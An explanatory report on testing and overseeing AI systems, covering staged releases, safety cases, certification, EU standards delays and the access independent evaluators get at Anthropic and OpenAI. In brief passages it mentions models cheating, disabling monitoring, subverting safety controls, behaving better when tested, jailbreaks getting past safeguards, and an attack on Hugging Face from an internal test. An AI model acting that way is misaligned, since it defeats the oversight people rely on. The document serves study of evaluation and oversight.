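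Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. They might first run the new version silently, recording what it would have done while the old one stays in use. When the four health systems switched to the second sepsis model, they instead kept the first running in the background, which let Wong, Currey and colleagues compare both on the same patients. Silent running suits a detector because both versions can process the same image. It is less useful for a coding agent because each edit changes the files the agent reads at its next step, and the silent version's edits are never applied.

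The next stage is to give the update to a few users. Suppose a company's coding agents handle 100,000 tasks a day, and 1% of these go to the new version. After 30 days without a deleted file, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the deletion rate. If the company updates its model every four weeks, the next version arrives before this trial ends. Sending 10% of tasks to the new version shortens the trial to three days, but a fault that takes a day to notice will then affect 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000. The company also needs a way to restore the old version, although doing so won't recover customer records that have already been deleted.

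All of this depends on monitoring that can detect failures, but in use there are usually no correct answers to check the system's outputs against. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes cars that save their data when the driver's actions differ from the software's output, so that people can review those moments. A driverless taxi can't use this method because it has no driver. Monitoring the inputs takes less work. If the taxi company sees the share of night scenes rise from 5% to 40%, it can predict the extra misses without labelling any images. It would still overlook the new reflective jackets if it tracked only the time of day. For a coding agent, a program can count deleted files and edits that programmers later reverse, but it can't count subtle mistakes that nobody has found yet.

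Retesting can also make a good update look bad if the test set has the wrong mix of conditions. Suppose retraining halves the detector's misses at night, from 10% to 5%, but doubles them by day, from 1% to 2%. On the test set, where 5% of scenes are at night, the miss rate rises from 1.45% to 2.15%. On the taxi company's roads, it falls from 4.6% to 3.2%. The taxi company should want this update, but a carmaker whose customers rarely drive at night should refuse it. The National Academies call for testing a retrained model in both the old conditions and the newly observed ones, which would reveal this trade-off if testers report the two results separately.

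### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally has to review a significant change to a device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Since December 2022, US law has also let the agency approve some changes before they exist, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

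- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another review if it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

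A plan like this would suit a sepsis alarm or the pedestrian detector, because the task stays fixed and somebody can write the acceptance test before the update exists. For the sepsis alarm, the plan could allow a hospital to retrain the model every year on its own records and install the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as before with no more false alarms.

The first item is already a problem for a general-purpose coding agent. A developer can write "further training to improve programming", but that training might also make the agent better at breaking into computers, and nobody can list all of a new model's abilities in advance. The tests would also become outdated, since a benchmark's pass mark gives no protection once every model reaches it. A plan could still set the procedure, for example by requiring a minimum number of days for outside testing, a staged release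 and a working way to restore the previous version. A regulator would then be approving how the developer makes changes, without knowing what the changes will be.

The National Academies explain that the US Air Force has long tested aircraft in two separate phases. Developmental testing, which corresponds roughly to verification, checks that the aircraft meets its technical specification and the contract. Operational testing, which corresponds roughly to validation, then checks whether typical crews can carry out a mission with it in conditions as close as possible to combat. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Even after entering service, an aircraft may take years to reach full capability.

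The National Academies conclude that this process fails for AI because it assumes a finished product. A deployed model will meet conditions that were missing from its training data, so testing and retraining have to continue after deployment. The Air Force wasn't ready for this in 2023. Its aircraft would have to record data in a form suitable for retraining, and units in a war zone may not have the connection to send it back.

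A full operational test is also too slow for a model that changes every few weeks. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. One solution is to freeze a version, test it thoroughly and keep using it. An air force that holds its own copy of a model can do this, but a company that reaches the model over the internet can do so only while the developer keeps that version available. Freezing a version also means missing later improvements. Some organisations still use Epic's first sepsis model, although a better one has existed since 2022.

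If users won't accept a frozen model, a testing office could run one full trial a year on the current version and compare the result with the developer's quick tests. If the quick tests had predicted the result, the office would have some reason to trust them for versions released between trials, but much less if the developer changed how it trains its models.

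## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

After the tests, somebody has to decide whether to sell the car, or whether to give the agent access to the company's code. They can base the decision on a pass mark, a capability threshold or a safety case.

### Pass marks and capability thresholds

A pass mark is a score that the system must reach, such as the carmaker's demand that the detector find 99% of pedestrians. It suits a fixed task, because engineers can choose the number before they see the results and an outsider can check the decision. Engineers also have to choose whether the mark applies to the score itself or to the lower end of its uncertainty interval. If the detector finds 992 of 1,000 pedestrians, it scores 99.2%, with a Wilson interval from 98.4% to 99.6%, so it passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

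A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to adding stronger safeguards. For example, a company might decide to restrict access to its coding agent once the agent can break into a well-defended network without help. The company chooses tests as a proxy for this ability, runs them, and adds the safeguards if the agent does well. A test fault that lowers the score, such as too small a token budget, can therefore lead the company to omit safeguards it needs. If the agent instead had to reach a minimum score before release, the same fault would only hold back a good product.

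An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies. All three planned tests to bring out a model's full abilities and set conditions for halting development if their safeguards fell short. But the companies wrote these policies themselves, can revise them, and interpret the test results. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to help choose its directors.

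Once a model crosses a threshold, someone still has to show that the new safeguards are good enough. A test score alone can't show this, because whether they are good enough also depends on who can use the model, what it can access and who is monitoring it.

### A safety case for the coding agent

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for the most capable general-purpose models and applies them to decisions about training as well as release. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody must still decide which risks are acceptable.

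The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A good case also states what would prove each claim wrong.

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to handle 100,000 tasks over the next year. Its top claim is that the agent has at most a 10% chance of damaging customers' records in that time. The agent could do so by writing harmful code that the company then releases, or by reaching the database directly. The supporting claims, with invented figures, might be these:

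| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes record-damaging code in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 test runs without a case | Real tasks differ from the tests, or the agent recognised the tests and behaved better |
| Reviewers and automated tests catch at least 99% of such code before release | They caught all 300 harmful changes that the company planted | The agent's own harmful changes are harder to spot than the planted ones |
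| The agent cannot reach the database directly | A proof from the network's connections and permissions | Somebody left a database password in a file that the agent can read |

If all three claims hold, the expected number of harmful changes that reach customers in a year is at most

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.1 ,$$

so the chance of at least one is no more than 10%. But multiplying the two rates is itself a step that needs support. The agent may make most of its harmful changes in obscure code that the reviewers don't understand either. If the reviewers caught only half of those changes, about five a year would reach customers.

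Writing the argument out also shows the company which evidence to collect again after an update. A new model needs new evidence for the first claim and probably the second, but the proof about the network remains valid until someone changes the network or its permissions.

### Bias and confidence

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports their claims and neglect the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases in general. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades.

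Defenders of safety cases reply that a separate team should try to defeat the argument. For the coding agent, that team could hide a password in a project file and see whether the agent uses it. A written argument makes this work easier than a bare score does, because its assumptions are stated and the team can attack each one. The reply is good if the team sees all the evidence and has no stake in the approval. Otherwise the team may share the writers' bias.

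A second criticism is that safety cases rarely state how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. Imagine that the reviewers are 95% sure of each of the three claims. The chance that at least one is false could then be as high as 15%. If they also assume the worst, that a false claim leads to damage within the year, the chance of damage could be as high as

$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.10 \approx 0.24 ,$$

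more than twice the figure in the top claim. Ten times as many clean test runs would cut the 0.10 to 0.01, but the total would still be about 16%. The company would do better to find out whether the planted changes resemble the agent's real mistakes.

Some defenders of safety cases want them to include such numbers. Others object that "95% sure" is itself a guess, and that a precise total can distract readers from the weakest claim. They prefer to list the open doubts and say what evidence would settle each one. Leaving out the number is reasonable for a bug in an export function but harder to accept for a catastrophe, because an argument that its readers are only 95% sure of can't by itself support a claim that the risk is one in a million.

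### Safety cases during training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run may continue, but its own rules mostly apply later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal use. OpenAI (2026) says that a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the basis for managing its most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument for an earlier check.

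A safety case for further training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Testing the latest saved version shows only what the model can do now, so the developer must also forecast how much it will improve before the next check and show that the sandbox and monitoring would still contain the improved model. More frequent checks make the forecast easier but interrupt training more often. Requiring a safety case would also require someone with the authority to reject a weak one and keep the run stopped.

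### Why aircraft certification fits badly

In certification, a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. For aircraft software, that assurance depends on traceable links between requirements and code, and a trained model lacks those links. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation to address this problem, as their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains.

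Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no certification method yet existed for such systems. They describe an alternative from the US Federal Aviation Administration that replaces detailed rules with three goals. The stated behaviour must be what people want, the product must behave as stated in foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the product must do no unacceptable harm. These goals suit a trained model better than tracing does, but Tambon and colleagues note that the goals are hard to enforce without a clear checklist. The approach didn't seem to be widely used in 2021.

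SAE and EUROCAE instead set objectives for how engineers develop the model. They also limit the risk by restricting the draft to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only if training ends before the model enters service. The draft excludes functions at levels A and B, where failures are most dangerous. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) had also limited its analysis to this kind of supervised learning, as a reasonable first step, but it covered systems at every level of danger.

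The draft covers models like the pedestrian detector, which is frozen after training, but not language models, partly because developers also train those by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second edition.

The committee has worked since 2019. SAE's first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee expected to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December.

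Regulators are still writing their rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposal for AI in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. By September 2026 it had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

### Standards that set a process

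None of the main standards and guidance documents sets a general pass level.

| Document | Subject | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324, a draft | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control | A process. Engineers take the performance requirements from the system they are building |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | A process. The manufacturer must write a safety case that addresses listed topics |
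| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI systems | A process for planning and carrying out tests |
| NIST's drafts on TEVV | Evaluation of AI systems | Terms and a process, both voluntary |

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the aviation draft, which had "Process Standard" in its title. Earlier ISO/IEC publications on AI were even less specific. Those that Tambon and colleagues examined in 2021 gave overviews of subjects such as robustness, without detailed requirements or risk levels.

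Standards writers have good reason to avoid a universal number, because an acceptable miss rate for a pedestrian detector depends on the car's speed, its brakes, and how many people cross the road. But without one, a certificate of compliance shows mainly that the developer followed the process. Two carmakers could both comply even if one's detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the other's misses 5%. SAE and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors, so somebody has to set those thresholds for each product.

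### How far missing standards delayed the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the request of the European Commission. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a system developed to such a standard gets a legal presumption of conformity once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal. Companies can comply without following such a standard, but they then have to justify their own methods and can't be sure that the authorities will accept them.

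The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" in September 2024, according to the Commission's amended request. The new deadline was August 2026, the month many of the high-risk duties were due to begin, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if the drafters had finished on time.

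The blogger adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a large committee. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts that did well in consultation to skip the final vote, a step their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus. The Commission could have written mandatory "common specifications" instead, but its officials told EU lawmakers that they lacked the time or resources, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (2025).

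In November 2025, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the duties could begin six months or a year, depending on the type of system, after the Commission found that support adequate. Lawmakers instead set fixed dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It moved the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

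The official documents show that missing standards were a main cause of the delay, but not the only one. In the Regulation's opening recitals, lawmakers blame late standards first, then late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives the same causes and adds delays in appointing the bodies that assess products. Even if the standards had been finished on time, some companies might have had nobody to assess their systems.

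Still, the Commission proposed to make the starting date depend on standards and other support, not on the appointment of authorities. That suggests it considered the lack of standards, or of a substitute for them, the more serious obstacle. The 16-month delay to the duties for listed uses is consistent with that, since the Council's timeline projected that the standards would be delivered in the second half of 2026, 15 to 20 months after the original deadline.

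These documents give the lawmakers' own justification, however, and don't estimate how much each cause contributed. The European Commission did no impact assessment because it considered its changes technical and saw no other options worth comparing. Lawmakers also faced pressure from industry. Euronews (2025) reports that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay, while critics called the proposal deregulation. The missing standards made a delay easy to defend, but the documents don't show whether lawmakers would have refused one if the standards had been ready.

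CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of the standards on 30 July 2026, three days after the Omnibus came into force. The standard covers quality management, so it too sets a process. Publication alone doesn't give companies the legal presumption. The European Commission first checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

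The new dates also give companies a reason to leave old models unchanged. Under the Regulation, a company that put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A company that retrains its sepsis alarm every year therefore needs to know whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, the company can avoid the new duties by continuing to sell the older and possibly less accurate version.

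## Independent evaluators and the access they get

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from the developer, who also decides how much of it outsiders see. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a model or a developer's practices, can check that evidence or collect its own. But it usually works under a contract with the developer that can limit what it finds and what it may publish.

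### Who can do the testing

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | Knows the model best, but may share its builders' blind spots | Wants to sell the model | Can stop a release or a training run |
| A nonprofit, such as METR | Whatever the developer agrees to | Often specialises in dangerous abilities | Needs the developer's goodwill to get access again | Can publish what its contract allows |
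| A commercial firm, such as Scale AI | Whatever its client agrees to | Has tested many companies' models | May sell other services to the same developer | Can report to its client |
| A government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to, or whatever the law lets it demand | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | Its government may want the country's AI companies to succeed | Can only advise, unless a law gives it more power |

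Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. Beth Barnes spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI before she founded METR in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She says she was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so having worked for a developer does not necessarily make an evaluator lenient.

METR cannot easily do its work without access from developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies provided computing credits and some non-public access. A company that disliked the results could decline to take part again. The post calls for formal arrangements in which developers commit to giving access.

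Commercial testers can have a more direct conflict of interest. In 2023, Scale AI's *Building Trust in AI* announced a testing service that OpenAI was already using, and described the firm as a "data partner" for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. A harsh test report could have lost Scale AI some of its other business. This conflict is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the firm softened any result.

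The US government's AI Safety Institute later chose the same firm, Scale AI, as its first independent evaluator. The firm's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could volunteer for a test and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could withhold poor results.

Government institutes also test models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the US and UK institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, produced answers the safeguards should have blocked. The US institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could publish this finding but had no power to make Anthropic fix the problem.

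### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with a public account can show that the coding agent a company sells has a flaw, but can say very little about a model the company uses only internally. The table gives examples of claims that each further level of access can support.

| Access | A claim it can support | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Users can talk the agent into deleting a backup | What the model can do without its filters |
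| An unreleased model with its filters off | The model can break into a test network | Whether it behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| The model's raw written reasoning | The model considered cheating before it did so | What it thought without writing it down, and how training shaped it |
| Internal documents and answers from staff | The developer's conclusion follows from its own evidence | Whether the developer left some evidence out |
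| Training data, intermediate versions and monitoring records | The agent tried to disable its monitoring during training | Incidents that the monitoring missed |
| Employee-like access | The evaluators found no serious gap in the developer's account after choosing for themselves where to look | Whatever they had no time to examine |

Evaluators with a higher level of access still need the levels below it. For example, an evaluator who reads internal documents still has to run the model to check whether the documents are right.

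By 2025 some evaluators had access in the middle of this range. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company let several organisations read GPT-5's raw reasoning, which helped them look for deliberate underperformance in tests. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report that year, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

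When a report relies on non-public evidence, readers have to trust an outsider's opinion of material they can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of a later Anthropic report says that the report relied substantially on such evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep it out of the public report.

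In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this access to assess whether agents working inside the companies might act against them. An evaluator with this access can also compare the four companies, which no company's own staff can do.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that access should go further. An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. One reason Apollo Research gives is July's attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Another is that some risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. Questioning a finished coding agent, for example, will not reveal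 whether the developer monitors every copy that its own engineers run.

Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports Apollo's main point.

### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

Developers used to have the final say over what evaluators published. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts did not limit its reasons for refusing approval. It offered every assessor payment regardless of the results, and some declined it.

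Publication was still the main difficulty a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because findings could leak trade secrets (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). One of its sources said Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on access.

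Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) appeared the next day and announced employee-like access for a METR team. It says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is building three tiers, which NDTV describes:

- At the first, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biology evaluator, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
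- At the second, it gets more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
- At the third, it has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Only METR is at this level.

The label "independent evaluator" therefore covers SecureBio, whose findings Anthropic can keep private, as well as METR, whose findings it can't.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the first, which looks for subversion. A model engages in subversion when it tries to undermine safety controls on itself or its successors. Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

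*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce refused payment, but OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and must approve each member of the team.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
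| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and intermediate models that bear on the agreed questions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
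| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo Research can suggest names | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
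| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with a restriction on what staff say | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
| Statements about limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes at length from Anthropic's post, which gives the terms of METR's access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo Research's access.

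Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring program was off for a week. Under the restriction on publishing what staff say, Apollo Research can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence, such as a log, independently shows it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps mistaken remarks out of a public report, but readers may learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

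Transluce's agreement has a bigger gap, because its team will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public report can cover only released models. If Apollo Research is right that the worst risks can arise before release, the report will omit the most important part of Transluce's work. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the unredacted findings.

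METR has a separate agreement with OpenAI, covering the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities within that run and searches for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This freedom is valuable because a developer that chooses the questions can steer an evaluator away from a weakness even if it withholds no documents. However, the freedom applies only to that run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

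Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies what happens inside models. It will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the "primary audience", though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a poor basis for an independent verdict, since Goodfire would be judging training runs it had helped to debug.

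### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". By the end of November, OpenAI had not provided it. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with an awkward story about the coding agent is unlikely to share it under that rule. Assessors who could read messages between colleagues might find the same problem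 without anyone having to come forward.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027, although the details aren't final.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI wasn't forced to run, but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention the pledge. The accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't specify employee-like access, so OpenAI could satisfy it and still fall short of what Altman promised.

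Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an assessment isn't independent if the company has the final say over much of what assessors investigate. That criticism is sound for any broad claim that OpenAI is safe, since the company chose what assessors could examine. But it is too strong as a general rule, because a team can still reach an honest conclusion about the records it was allowed to see. Transluce also has the right to publish which records it asked for and didn't get.

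Interviews also depend on whether staff feel free to speak. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest dismissals expose the danger of self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he writes as an advocate. How strongly the dismissals support his argument depends on the reasons for them. Employees who believe a colleague lost a job for raising safety concerns will probably tell an assessor less. A dismissal for an unrelated breach of confidentiality should worry them less, but they may not be able to tell why the colleague was dismissed.

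### Whether six people can assess a large laboratory

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Krell expects METR's six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the company's internal documents.

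Some arithmetic supports him. Six people working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks have

$$6 \times 40 \times 17 = 4{,}080 \text{ hours}.$$

If evaluators did nothing but read transcripts, at ten minutes each, they could read about 24,500 in the time available. Suppose the company's agents produce a million transcripts in that time and ten of them record sabotage. A random sample of 24,500 would have only about a 22% chance of including any of the ten.

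Evaluators can use AI to screen the records first, but METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that AI analysis can be unreliable. According to Mother Jones, three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

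The sampling problem is much less serious when the team tests a definite claim. If Anthropic states that its monitoring covers every internal agent, the team can refute this by finding one agent that isn't covered, which is far easier than confirming the claim. Six capable people with employee-like access might find such an agent in an afternoon.

In early November, METR published a report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own model development, according to NPR. The report alarmed some people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation, so a small evaluator can publish uncomfortable findings about a company that gives it access.

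A larger team would help only if it had the expertise to do the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the first team leaves tests that others can rerun, the next team can spend its time on something new.

### Who gains from outside evaluation

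Critics can argue that outside evaluation mainly serves the developers. The companies get expert help in finding faults, and they can point to the evaluators when people call for a slowdown. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, AI companies pitch external evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing its development. Scale AI advertised its tests for the US institute partly as a way for developers to improve their models' performance before release. The companies also choose their evaluators, and a bad report does not oblige them to stop.

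A law requiring outside assessment would be useless if nobody could carry it out. Evaluators need to learn how a laboratory keeps its records, which documents to ask for and how companies use confidentiality to limit a report. They can learn little of this from public accounts. Transluce will document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard, which will give later evaluators and lawmakers a record of what access a company was willing to grant.

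This reply is convincing for pilots that produce methods and findings outsiders can use, and weak for others. Transluce's list of declined requests would help a legislator decide which kinds of access to make compulsory, while Goodfire's private advice on a training run would mostly help OpenAI. Pilots could also make matters worse if legislators took them as proof that no law was needed.

### What the law requires

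The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that searched for a qualified evaluator but couldn't find one. The second exception strengthens the case for training evaluators now, because companies will find it harder to use as more qualified evaluators become available.

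Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including the source code, even if the company hasn't invited an evaluation. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

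For outside evaluation, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only that large frontier developers publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would have encouraged assessment without requiring it, but developers would have had an incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them.

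The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have relied on cooperation that companies can withdraw. Both institutes began without legal power to demand a model or block its release. Their influence comes from technical skill, knowledge that private evaluators lack, and companies' wish to stay on good terms with governments.

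Courts can order a company to hand over internal messages relevant to a case, whereas OpenAI's embedded assessors have no access to its Slack. But courts usually act after the harm. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations.

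## How much is spent on testing and on capability

Even an evaluator with full access needs money for staff and computing. Krishnan (2026) claims in *Series A* that trillions have gone into generating intelligence and comparatively little into measuring it. He had a reason to stress this gap, because he runs Vals AI, which sells benchmarks, and was announcing a \$40 million investment in the company. The published figures mostly support his claim, but they leave out what may be the largest part of spending on tests.

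### Published figures

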